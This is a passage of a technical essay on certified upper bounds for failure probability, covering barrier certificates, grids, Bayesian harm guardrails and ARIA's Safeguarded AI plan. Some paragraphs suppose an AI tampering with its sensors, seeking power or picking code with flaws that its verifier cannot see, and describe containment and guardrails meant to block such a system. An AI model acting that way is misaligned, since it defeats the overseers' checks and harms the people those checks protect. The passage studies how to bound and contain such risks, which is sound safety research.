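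Another choice is *B* = exp(37.5(*x*² − 1)), whose expected value exactly doubles in each step by a standard formula for Gaussian variables. The additive rule gives no useful bound here, because *B* is close to 1 near the edge of the safe set and doubling it there adds almost 1. But by the same proof, if the expected value of *B* grows by at most a factor *g* ≥ 1 per step, the failure probability is at most *gᵀB*(start). This gives 2¹⁰ × exp(−37.5), or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

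For this system, the exact distribution of *x* at each step is known. Adding up the probabilities of being outside the safe set at each of the ten steps shows that the true failure probability is below 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

| *B* | Expected growth per step | Bound, 10 steps | Bound, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*² | at most 0.01 | 0.1 | vacuous |
| *x*⁴ | at most 0.00036 | 0.0036 | 0.36 |
| exp(37.5(*x*² − 1)) | doubles | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | vacuous |
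| exp(35(*x*² − 1)) | at most 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| True probability | | below 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | below 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

All these bounds are sound, and they differ only because they use different functions. At *x* = 0.1, an ordinary state for this system, *x*² is 0.01, far above the real risk. The exponential functions are tiny there because they fall off about as fast as the tails of the Gaussian distribution.

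The two exponential barriers look almost the same, but the one that doubles gives a vacuous bound after 55 steps. Reducing 37.5 to 35 lets the pull towards 0 outweigh the noise near the edge, so the additive rule works again and the bound is only 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ even over a million steps.

This approach can also avoid the exponential growth with dimension. Suppose a system has ten coordinates that each follow the rule above, and it fails if any of them leaves the safe range. The sum of the ten barriers is a barrier for the whole system, and it gives a bound ten times as large, 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ over ten steps. The noise in different coordinates doesn't have to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

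### Finding a barrier

These barriers were easy to find because the system is linear and the noise is Gaussian. For more complicated systems, a program usually searches for a barrier among polynomials. To show that a polynomial is never negative, the program tries to write it as a sum of squares, which standard optimisation software can do. The three conditions become constraints that certain polynomials be sums of squares. According to Santoyo and colleagues, polynomials of higher degree tend to give tighter bounds but need more computation.

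If the controller isn't fixed, the program has to find a controller and a barrier together. This problem is generally non-convex, so a solver may stop at a solution that is far from the best. Common methods alternate between improving the barrier with the controller fixed and improving the controller with the barrier fixed.

A failed search for a certificate doesn't show that the system is unsafe. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) states that, for nonlinear systems in general, no conclusion about safety follows without a valid certificate. A grid is more informative here because it also gives a lower bound on the failure probability.

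### Comparisons with grids

Gracia and Lahijanian describe barrier methods as more conservative than abstractions and often limited to a fixed number of steps. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, give a direct comparison. Their system is a random walk, *x′* = *x* + *w*, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. It starts anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25 and has to stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. Subtracting their safety probabilities from 1 gives these upper bounds on failure:

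| Method | Upper bound on failure |
|---|---|
| Polynomial barrier, degree 2 | 0.999 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 4 | 0.173 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 8 | 0.162 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 16 | 0.161 |
| Neural-network barrier | 0.198 |
| Interval grid, 20 cells | 0.249 |
| Interval grid, 100 cells | 0.025 |
| True probability | 0.012 |

The coarse grid gives a looser bound than every barrier except the one of degree 2. The finer grid's bound is within about a factor of two of the true failure probability, while the best barrier's bound is 14 times too high. Raising the barrier's degree from 8 to 16 hardly tightens the bound.

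Laurenti and Lahijanian trace the slack to two sources. The shape of *B* overestimates the risk in safe states, and the constant *c* must be large enough for the state where *B* rises fastest but is added at every step, wherever the system is. In an extreme case, the barrier is 1 in unsafe states and 0 everywhere else. This barrier doesn't overestimate the risk in safe states, but the walk leaves the safe set from its edge with a probability of about 0.5, so *c* is 0.5 and the bound over ten steps is vacuous.

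They also show that barriers with a constant *c*, unlike interval grids with exact transition intervals, are not generally guaranteed to converge to the true probability.

The table still makes barriers look looser than they have to be, because all of its barriers use the additive rule. For the same random walk, the expected value of *B* = cosh(7.5*x*)/cosh(7.5) grows by a factor of 1.32 per step. At the worst starting point, *x* = 0.25, *B* is 0.0037, so the bound is 1.32¹⁰ × 0.0037, or about 0.06. This is much tighter than the bound from the polynomial of degree 16, but looser than the bound from the grid with 100 cells.

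More recent methods also drop the single constant and let *B* be a different function at each step, as long as its expected value doesn't rise from one step to the next. The tightest choice is the exact probability of failing in the remaining time, which value iteration would compute if it could handle infinitely many states. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) starts from the value iteration recursion. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) uses time-varying barriers for systems with moving obstacles and reports tighter bounds than earlier methods gave.

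For continuous-time systems, *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that if the failure probability is strictly below the required limit, some polynomial barrier certifies that the system meets the limit. The proof assumes that the noise acts in every direction and that the safe set has a regular boundary. Under these assumptions, barrier bounds can come arbitrarily close to the true failure probability, but an analyst still has to find the polynomial, which may have a high degree.

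The computation also depends on the polynomial's degree. A polynomial of degree 4 in ten variables has 1,001 coefficients, far fewer than the cells in a ten-dimensional grid, but one of degree 16 has 5.3 million, and the sum-of-squares constraints are larger still. Laurenti and Lahijanian therefore regard high-dimensional systems as a challenge for both methods. The computation needed to check that a neural network is a valid barrier also grows exponentially with the dimension.

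Researchers are extending barriers to cover requirements about the order of events, such as "after a fault, always return to base". ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists an active project on certificates for such requirements, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham.

### Bounds from finitely many program paths

If the world model is a probabilistic program, it may have infinitely many paths, but a few of them often account for nearly all of the probability. *Static Analysis for Probabilistic Programs* (Sankaranarayanan, Chakarov and Gulwani, 2013) uses this to compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds from finitely many paths. The upper bound on failure is the probability of the explored paths that fail plus the probability of all unexplored paths. The lower bound leaves out the unexplored paths, so the gap between the bounds is exactly the unexplored probability.

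Suppose a program tries to send a message. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, crashes the system with probability 0.001, and otherwise leads to another attempt. The true crash probability is 0.001/0.901, or about 0.00111.

| Attempts explored | Unexplored probability | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.00100 | 0.10000 |
| 3 | 0.00097 | 0.00111 | 0.00208 |
| 6 | 0.0000009 | 0.00111 | 0.00111 |

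This works well because long runs are rare, but it fails when the probability is spread thinly over many paths. *Quantitative Analysis of Assertion Violations in Probabilistic Programs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a race between a tortoise and a hare. The tortoise starts at position 40 and the hare at 0. In each round, the tortoise moves forward by 1, and the hare jumps forward by 2 with probability 0.5. The race ends when either reaches 100, and the program's assertion is that the tortoise has reached 100.

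Every path involves at least 50 coin tosses, so none has a probability above 2⁻⁵⁰. Exploring a billion paths would cover less than a millionth of the total probability, so the upper bound would still be practically 1. The analysis has to treat many paths together, either by merging runs that reach the same positions or by using a formula.

### Exponential bounds on assertion violation

Wang and colleagues look for a function of the form *f*(*x*, *y*) = exp(*ax* + *by* + *d*), where *x* and *y* are the positions of the tortoise and the hare. The function must be at least 1 whenever the hare has won, and its expected value must not rise in any round. These are the conditions for a barrier with *c* = 0, so *f*(40, 0) is an upper bound on the probability that the hare wins.

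Their algorithm turns the search for *a*, *b* and *d* into a convex optimisation problem that a standard solver can handle. The resulting bound is 1.52 × 10⁻⁷. The hare wins only if it jumps at least 50 times in the first 59 rounds, and the probability of this is 2.6 × 10⁻⁸. The bound is therefore about six times too high, which is close for such a rare event.

For programs whose updates and conditions are linear, the algorithm comes as close as desired to the best bound of this exponential form. That bound may still be above the true probability. On the benchmarks, Wang and colleagues improved on earlier upper bounds by factors from 1.07 to 1.3 × 10²⁰⁶⁹, and no computation took longer than 1.72 seconds. Some of the results are:

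| Program and event | Earlier upper bound | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A random sum ends at least 25 above its mean | 0.080 | 0.074 |
| Coupon collector takes more than 100 steps | 0.006 | 0.00007 |
| Coupon collector takes more than 500 steps | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| One-dimensional walk from 10 violates its assertion | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.8 × 10⁻²⁰⁸ |

The earlier bound in the last row comes from the approach of *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016), which uses a quantity that on average moves away from the dangerous region by at least a fixed amount per step.

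The improvement factors compare one bound with another, so they don't measure how far either is from the true failure probability. Their practical value also varies. If the allowed failure probability is 10⁻⁶, the new bound for the random walk changes the verdict from "unknown" to "meets the limit". Tightening a bound from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻⁴⁰ makes no practical difference, because the chance that the program misdescribes the real system is much larger than either number.

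The method doesn't allow nondeterminism, so the program must assign a probability to every choice it leaves open, and the method would not directly cover a world model with an attacker. Wang and colleagues also supplied the invariants by hand, describing the possible variable values at each point in the program, although other tools can generate these. Their lower bounds also require a proof that the program terminates with probability 1. Without it, a run that goes on forever could make a lower bound too high, as with the hovering drone in the check of finite certificates.

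### Uncertainty about the world model

All the bounds so far are relative to a single world model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider an AI system that has several theories about the world and doesn't know which is right. A guardrail blocks any action whose upper bound on the probability of harm exceeds a threshold, as does the monitor for software agents that Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe.

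The calculation is Bayesian. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and the data raise or lower it to give a posterior probability. Averaging the theories' predictions of harm could underestimate the risk if the true theory is a pessimistic minority. The guardrail therefore uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible:

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of all theories ranked at or above it.
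3. Report the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories gives for the proposed action.

Let *P*\* be the prior probability of the true theory. If α is less than δ*P*\*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the reported number is a correct upper bound at all times and for all actions simultaneously. The observations don't have to be independent and may depend on the system's earlier actions.

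The proof is another barrier argument. Let *B* be δ*P*\* divided by the current posterior of the true theory. *B* starts at δ, and its expected value never rises when the true theory generates the data. It reaches 1 only if the posterior falls to δ*P*\*, so the probability of this ever happening is at most δ. Otherwise, the posterior stays above α, so step 2 keeps the true theory and the maximum in step 3 includes the true probability of harm.

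### Confidence against tightness

In an invented example, three theories each have a prior of 1/3. After some data, their posteriors are 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001. The probability of harm from an action is 0.001 under the first theory, 0.02 under the second and 0.6 under the third.

| α | Theories kept | Bound on harm | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | first | 0.001 | just under 40% |
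| 0.01 | first and second | 0.02 | just under 97% |
| 0.0005 | all three | 0.6 | just under 99.85% |

Raising the confidence level brings in less plausible theories, and just one of them can greatly increase the bound. The average prediction is 0.0035, but it isn't a guaranteed bound. Bengio and colleagues also prove a version without the ranking, which takes the largest product of posterior and harm probability and divides it by δ*P*\*. In this example, that version gives about 0.2 at 97 per cent confidence, ten times the bound in the table, and is vacuous at 99.85 per cent.

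The guarantee weakens as the number of theories grows, because the prior probability of the true theory usually shrinks. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95 per cent confidence requires α below 0.00005.

If the observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, the guardrail can use a simpler rule. It picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, and takes that theory's harm probability as the upper bound. This bound is eventually correct, but an analyst can't tell from the theorem whether there is enough data yet for it to hold.

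Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten possible actions per turn and up to 25 turns. The rewards depend on a hidden list of ten binary digits, so there are 1,024 possible theories. A reward above a threshold counts as an explosion and ends the game. With α close to 0, the guardrails rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. They rarely intervened when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimates at large α were usually too low.

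Even a threshold of 0.1 per action is loose, because risk compounds over a game. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions at that level of risk would lead to an explosion in 93 per cent of games.

### What the Bayesian bound assumes

The true theory must be on the list and have a positive prior. If it doesn't, the data may favour the closest available theory, whose estimate of harm can be too low. The list must also be finite or countable, and each theory must give a probability of harm for every action. For a complex theory, computing that probability is the same verification problem as before. If the verifier uses an upper bound instead of the exact probability, the result is still sound, but any looseness in that bound carries over to it.

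Search errors are more dangerous here than in the search for a barrier, because overlooking the most pessimistic plausible theory may produce a bound that is too low, whereas failing to find a good barrier produces a loose bound or none. The bound can also be too low if a neural network only approximates the posteriors. In the blog post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that more computation can bring such approximations closer to the true posteriors, but lists correcting approximation errors and avoiding massive overestimates of harm as open problems.

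The data about harm can also be misleading. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when the system's sensors record it. Both fit the data equally well as long as the sensors work, but if someone tampers with the sensors, the second theory will fit better. With a small enough α, the guardrail is very likely to keep both theories until the sensors first fail. It could then block the first attempt at tampering, provided that tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

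### Later work

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) adds trusted mentors. A Bayesian agent hands control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes following its own plan risky. The paper proves that the agent's average performance approaches that of the best mentor, and that its own plan doesn't trigger any given simple event before a mentor has. The second guarantee limits new kinds of harm, but it doesn't apply once a mentor has caused the event. A version that a computer could run remains future work.

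A different question is whether training might produce a dangerous predictor in the first place. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, study a system trained only to estimate probabilities from a fixed set of data. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind a guardrail would still raise the risk of a specified harm above a threshold. Their bound is

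probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, and *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

They argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. These arguments are less direct than a barrier certificate, which a checker can confirm one step at a time. The result also measures harm by the Bayesian posterior instead of the true probabilities, so a predictor can meet the definition of safe and still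 miss a hazard that the data don't reveal.

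## When a certified bound is too loose to use

A guardrail blocks an action if the upper bound on harm exceeds a limit, so the only thing that matters about the bound is which side of the limit it lies on. A bound can be far from the true risk and still settle the decision, or very close to it and settle nothing. For a limit τ, a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *U*, there are three cases:

- If *U* ≤ τ, the action meets the limit and can go ahead.
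- If *L* > τ, the action breaks the limit, and a finer abstraction won't change that.
- If *L* ≤ τ < *U*, the bounds leave the question open.

These examples use invented numbers and a limit of 0.01:

| Lower bound | True risk | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000001 | 0.009 | Permit |
| 0.0098 | 0.0099 | 0.0101 | Undecided |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 1 | Forbid |

The first upper bound is 900,000 times the true risk, but it is still below the limit. The second is 2 per cent above the true risk, but the limit lies between the two, so the bound can't show that the limit is met. In the third row the upper bound is vacuous, but the lower bound is above the limit, which shows that the risk is too high.

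An action whose true risk is within the limit passes exactly when the slack in its upper bound is no larger than its safety margin, the limit minus the true risk. If an abstraction adds more than the limit to the risk of every action, nothing passes, not even an action with no risk. If it multiplies every risk by the same factor, the effect is milder. Gracia and Lahijanian's best bound for a three-dimensional vehicle was about three times the simulated failure rate. If that ratio held everywhere, a limit of 0.3 on the bound would pass the same actions as a limit of about 0.1 on the true risk.

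A guardrail has to treat "undecided" as "forbid", or it would let through actions that might break the limit. The lower bound therefore affects only what the developers do next, not what the system does.

### Choosing between actions

Slack does more damage when it varies from one action to another. Suppose a system can do a task in two ways:

| Action | True risk | Upper bound | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
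| A | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.199 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

A system that takes the action with the lowest upper bound picks B, which is 50 times as likely to cause a failure as A. A limit of 0.1 on the bound also permits B and blocks A. Over 100 independent choices, the probability of at least one failure is 0.994 with B and 0.095 with A.

Both bounds are sound, and the rule guarantees that the chosen action's risk is at most 0.06, but not that the chosen action is the safer one. Lower bounds would show that the order is unproven. For example, if the verifier bounds A's risk between 0 and 0.2 and B's between 0.04 and 0.06, the ranges overlap, so either action could be safer. Refining the abstraction of A until its upper bound falls below 0.04 would prove that A is safer.

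Uneven slack can also affect what a system learns. David Dalrymple's original thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme (2024) lists "probabilistic shielding" among the methods for training a controller. Shielding makes training more efficient by excluding actions that the verifier would reject. With a limit of 0.1, a controller trained this way would never try A and would become good at B. The thesis also proposes adapting a frontier model into a network that is easy to verify. That reduces slack, and simple behaviour is often safe, but a network can be easy to verify without being safe.

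### Risk budgets

A limit on the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk, so a regulator may prefer to set a risk budget for a year or a fleet. If each action's bound holds whatever happened before it, the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the bounds, even if the failures aren't independent.

When each action's upper bound is counted against a risk budget, slack in the bound uses up the budget just as real risk does. Suppose the budget is 0.01 per year, and each action has a true risk of 10⁻⁷ but an upper bound of 10⁻⁴. The system has to stop for the year after 100 actions, when their total real risk is only about 10⁻⁵. With exact bounds, it could have taken 100,000 actions.

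Adding up the bounds can itself introduce slack. If all 100 actions fail exactly when the same component is defective, and the probability of a defect is 10⁻⁴, the sum is 0.01 but the probability that any action fails is only 10⁻⁴. A single bound on the whole run avoids counting the defect 100 times, but the verifier then has to analyse a longer and more complicated run.

Aviation regulators use a budget of this kind. AMC 25.1309, the European guidance on system safety for large aeroplanes, starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about 10 per cent of accidents caused by system failures. It therefore limits the total probability of serious accidents from such failures to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. It then assumes that an aeroplane has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, a number it admits is arbitrary, and allots 10⁻⁹ to each.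 The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for a large early release of radioactive material.

For a controller that acts ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, these figures leave very little room per step:

| Event | Benchmark | Per hour | Per control step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic failure condition in an aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
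| Reactor core damage | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Large early release | 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The grid-based bounds in published benchmarks are far above the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹, and most lie between 0.01 and 1 for runs of 10 to 100 steps. Even the usual solver tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is a thousand times the aviation figure. If the gap in the two-dimensional car-parking problem kept shrinking in proportion to the cell width, a gap of 10⁻⁹ would require about 7 × 10¹⁷ cells.

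A good formula can do much better on a simple system. The exponential barrier for the one-dimensional system with Gaussian noise grows by at most 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ per step. At ten steps a second, the bound is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, which is within the aviation limit. Nobody has shown anything comparable for a world model that includes people and learned components.

Engineers rely heavily on redundancy to meet such limits. If two independent channels each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻¹⁰. An abstraction that doesn't record their independence allows them to always fail together, so its bound is 10⁻⁵. Recording independence tightens the bound by a factor of 100,000, but the bound is then sound only if the channels have no common cause of failure.

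Nobody has settled on a limit for the failure probability of advanced AI. The original Safeguarded AI thesis leaves the permitted share of unsafe outcomes as *p* per cent. Dalrymple gives a figure in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, an online post about an earlier version of the proposal, in which a system searches for a plan that scores well on a measure such as whether a catastrophe occurs. Dalrymple suggests capping the score at a reasonable probability of success, "e.g. 98%", because a system can always raise its chance of success by gaining power. Some benchmark bounds could meet a failure limit set at the remaining 2 per cent. But 35 independent plans that each carried a 2 per cent risk would have about an even chance of at least one failure, so such a limit makes sense only for very few plans. A much lower limit would reduce this risk but restore the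 incentive to gain power, which the cap is meant to remove.

### The argument that overestimating risk is harmless

Many supporters of guaranteed safe AI would accept loose bounds as a price worth paying. A commenter on Dalrymple's post doubted that model checking was feasible even in principle. The state and action spaces would be too large to cover completely, so the verifier would either miss some cases or depend on how well somebody had merged the states. Dalrymple replied that interval MDP abstraction can give sound bounds in finite time, even for a model with uncountably many states. The bounds might not be tight enough to justify trusting the proposed policy, but then the policy would stay in its box, and the result would be "a flop rather than a foom". ("Foom" is slang for an AI system that rapidly improves itself out of human control.)

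Kolly and Segerie (2023), in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of the plan that Dalrymple proofread, likewise count it as an advantage that the plan would not destroy the world through an AI race if it failed. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. No dangerous policy gets an upper bound below the limit.
2. No policy acts in the world without such a bound.
3. Doing nothing is safe.
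4. Nobody uses a less safe system instead.
5. The people in charge keep the limit where it is, however often the verifier says no.

If all five are true, overestimating risk costs only usefulness.

The first premise is soundness, and slack doesn't threaten it.

The second is about containment. In Dalrymple's plan, a powerful AI system searches for policies inside a secure computing environment, and only a much smaller policy leaves it. The post calls for limits on the complexity of the plans that leave, strict control of physical access, automatic erasure if somebody invades the data centre, and formal verification of the environment before anyone trains a model large enough to cause a serious accident. If the bounds are vacuous, the developers still have to guard the dangerous system they built, but they get no use from it.

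Doing nothing is safe if a plan has not started, but a drone in mid-air has to do something. If the bound on failure probability is 0.2 for flying on and 0.3 for landing, and the limit is 0.1, the verifier rejects both, but the drone will still do one of them. The original thesis therefore includes a backup policy, which the system switches to when it fails to verify the main policy. The backup does the task less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. It needs a tight bound too, which is easier to get for a simple manoeuvre than for a whole mission.

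Checking during operation, which the thesis also proposes, can tighten bounds because the verifier only has to cover the present situation. For the merged drone, the bound from "in the air" is 0.5. If a monitor detects that the drone currently has no fault, the drone will land in the next step with probability 0.8. With probability 0.2 it stays in the air, where the bound of 0.5 still applies, so the overall bound is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. This is the true maximum, obtained without refining the abstraction.

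Blocking an action can also leave a danger in place. Suppose an AI system proposes a security patch for a hospital's software. The patch has a 0.001 probability of causing a harmful breakdown, but the certified bound on that probability is 0.03, which is above the limit of 0.01, so the guardrail blocks it. If attackers have a 0.05 probability of causing the same harm through the unpatched flaw, blocking the patch makes that harm 50 times more likely.

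The specification in the original thesis would not count this loss. It bounds the probability that the AI system harms somebody who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing, so doing nothing never counts as harm. Because the specification assumes the third premise, a proof that the system meets the specification can't show whether that premise is true.

Dalrymple's thesis takes the fourth premise most seriously. It argues that a system's safety doesn't matter unless people will accept the system in place of less safe ones. Under its theory of how the world might cooperate, the safe route has to take less than 15 years and yield more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. A verifier that refuses nearly everything would yield almost nothing. The earlier post relies on worldwide limits on computing power, enforced by monitoring, to stop others from deploying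 an unsafe system first. Kolly and Segerie conclude that the plan requires robust global coordination.

Loose bounds also make the fifth premise harder to maintain. An operator who sees 99 out of 100 actions rejected, and knows that most of them were fine, will want a higher limit. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.2 would admit action A from the earlier example, whose true risk is 0.001, but also any action whose true risk is 0.2.

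The argument is therefore strong for a single plan that developers have time to examine in a secure environment, with no competitor about to act, but weak for a controller that has to act every tenth of a second or for a company whose rivals don't use a verifier.

### Code with unknown flaws

In an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, one commenter objects to relying on conservative models at all. The commenter argues that the hard part is getting a model that predicts the world well, and that being conservative relative to that model doesn't help much. The commenter's example, credited there to Fabien, is the zero-day, a flaw that a program's maintainers don't yet know about. A world model would have to tell code with a zero-day from safe code, or nobody would ever be able to run any code. The commenter thinks that telling them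 apart probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI system itself has.

Merging programs into groups can, in the extreme case, make the bound too loose to use. If a group contains both safe programs and a flawed program that is certain to cause harm, the bound is 1 for every program in the group. Any limit below 1 then blocks all of them, and a limit of 1 blocks none.

One way to tighten the bound is to assign a probability to the flaw. The original thesis requires an upper limit on the probability of harm, which need not be zero. If 1 program in 1,000 has a zero-day, and the choice of program doesn't depend on which ones are flawed, the risk of running one program is at most 0.001, which is within a limit of 0.01. But an AI system that writes or selects the program may recognise flaws that the world model can't, and it could pick a flawed one every time. The average of 0.001 then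 doesn't apply to the programs it picks, and the sound bound is 1 again.

Another proposal is to accept estimates that converge on the right answer. After the first version of the thesis, Dalrymple widened it in this direction to cover levels 7 to 9 of Dalrymple and colleagues' verifier scale, provided that the weaker estimates involve an adversarial search for bad cases. But such an estimate isn't a sound bound, so the first premise of the harmlessness argument may fail. Convergence doesn't solve the zero-day problem either, because more computation only brings the estimate closer to what the world model implies, and even a perfect estimate will treat safe and flawed code alike if the world model does.

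The most promising reply is to ask narrower questions. A defender of the agenda in the same discussion points out that the world model only has to predict the variables relevant to the specification, within the range of outputs the AI system may produce. Engineers can already prove that a cryptographic protocol is unbreakable under stated assumptions without modelling its users. They can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the whole climate. Similarly, a proof that an AI system never communicates outside a trusted channel might need only a modest model.

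Kolly and Segerie report an example of Dalrymple's that shows why a crude model can be enough. Even someone who knows nothing about music can protect their hearing by keeping the sound level below 80 decibels. The rule is conservative, since brief louder sounds may do no harm, but it still permits a great deal of music. It works because one easily measured quantity separates most of the safe cases from the dangerous ones, and no such quantity is known for zero-days.

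The commenter is not persuaded and argues that predicting a safety-relevant variable may be as hard as predicting everything else, since any number of intermediate events can influence it. Conventional tools can already check bridges and some properties of code, so the commenter asks for cases where a specially built world model would allow checks that those tools can't do. The defender suggests a detailed model of the human body, which could be used to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. That model would have to cover one subject in depth, whereas a language model like GPT-3 covers many subjects shallowly. The body model would be useful for an AI system that designs drugs, even if the model left out much of what the system had learned.

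No one has built such a model of the body, so this part of the dispute remains open. Software does have a working example of a narrow proof. Proofcraft (2026), a company that verifies the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), announced in August 2026 that it had completed the security proofs for seL4 on the widely used AArch64 processor architecture. The proofs show, under a published list of assumptions, that the kernel isolates applications from one another, so an attack on an unimportant application can't spread to a critical one.

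This avoids the zero-day objection because the proof covers anything an application could do to its neighbours, so nobody has to decide whether the application contains an unknown flaw. The result also has no numerical slack, since the probability of a violation within the model is zero. But a flaw can still do harm inside its own application or through a channel that the application is allowed to use.

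### ARIA's programme since May 2026

Safeguarded AI set out to test the broader idea on physical systems, but its plans have changed twice. In November 2025 the programme cancelled its machine-learning strand, which would have given one organisation £18 million to develop AI that could carry out the whole workflow. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would probably arrive without it.

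ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications as well. According to ARIA's programme page, the round was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to give people access to AI than a general-purpose chat interface. It had depended on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, which the pace of progress had ruled out. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann became director.

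| | Original thesis (2024) | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main demonstration | An AI controller or decision tool for a physical system, with quantitative safety guarantees | Security-critical software with machine-checked proofs |
| Machine learning | A dedicated team | Cancelled, with the money going to verification tools |
| Route to lower risk | International agreement to use powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper | A society that withstands attacks and failures better |
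| Probabilistic bounds | Central to the demonstration | Part of the theory work and of possible later applications |

Ammann now promises to deliver an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to produce formally verified work, and demonstrations on important systems, before the programme ends in late 2027. Ammann expects the most important applications to come later, from other people. Energy, transport and medical devices are still candidates for when the tools are mature, and one suggested design combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller under a single certificate. It is unclear whether there will be another round of funding for applications in 2027.

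ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million for the first demonstrations, on targets that range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. Under ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals, each team works in eight-week cycles. The team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for one week, and the last week is for review. The cycle includes attacks because a proof holds only relative to its specification. According to the call, the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit a real method of attack, and some trusted components may not behave as assumed.

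These projects will provide good evidence about how much software people can verify and how often a proven component still fails under attack. They will provide little evidence about how loose probability bounds are, because most of the properties are yes-or-no. The theory strand is closer to that question. According to ARIA, the strand's goal is a language in which people can model, and "soundly over approximate", a wide range of application domains. The planned output is a dissertation-length definition of that language. Nobody will know how tight the resulting bounds are until somebody uses the language on a real system.

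### What cheap proofs can and cannot change

Formal proofs have required a lot of skilled labour. According to ARIA's call, the original verification of seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. AI systems are quickly reducing this effort. The call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications by Bursuc and colleagues, on which ordinary language models produced code with a valid proof for 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus/Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Models have improved considerably since then.

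AI systems could do the same kind of search for probability bounds by proposing a barrier function, a better partition of the states, or the invariants that Wang and colleagues supplied by hand. If the checker is correct, a bad proposal wastes some computing time but can't produce a false bound. In the post, Dalrymple expects the search for certificates to depend on such help, since existing model-checking methods are unlikely to scale well. Dalrymple also expects the certificates to combine several kinds of argument instead of relying on one large grid.

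How far this can lower a bound depends on where the slack is. Suppose a simple method gives the merged drone an upper bound of 0.6:

| Quantity | Value | What can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported upper bound | 0.6 | A better certificate for the same abstraction |
| Abstraction's maximum | 0.5 | A finer partition or a different kind of abstraction |
| World model's maximum | 0.1 | A change to the drone, or new information about how it behaves |

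Proof search can't lower the bound below 0.5 while the abstraction stays fixed. A bound of 0.4 is false for the abstract drone, so a correct checker rejects any certificate for it. An AI system could propose that the abstraction also record whether there is a fault, which lowers the bound to 0.1. The bound can't go lower unless the world model changes. Making the drone land immediately after every fault would lower the maximum failure probability to 0.01, but that is an engineering decision for the developer.

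Even when search is fast, checking the result can take too much computation. An AI system might quickly identify the right grid for a ten-dimensional system, but if the grid has 6 × 10¹⁴ cells, the checker can't go through them all. Fast search helps most when a short certificate exists but is hard to find, such as a barrier function that covers every state at once.

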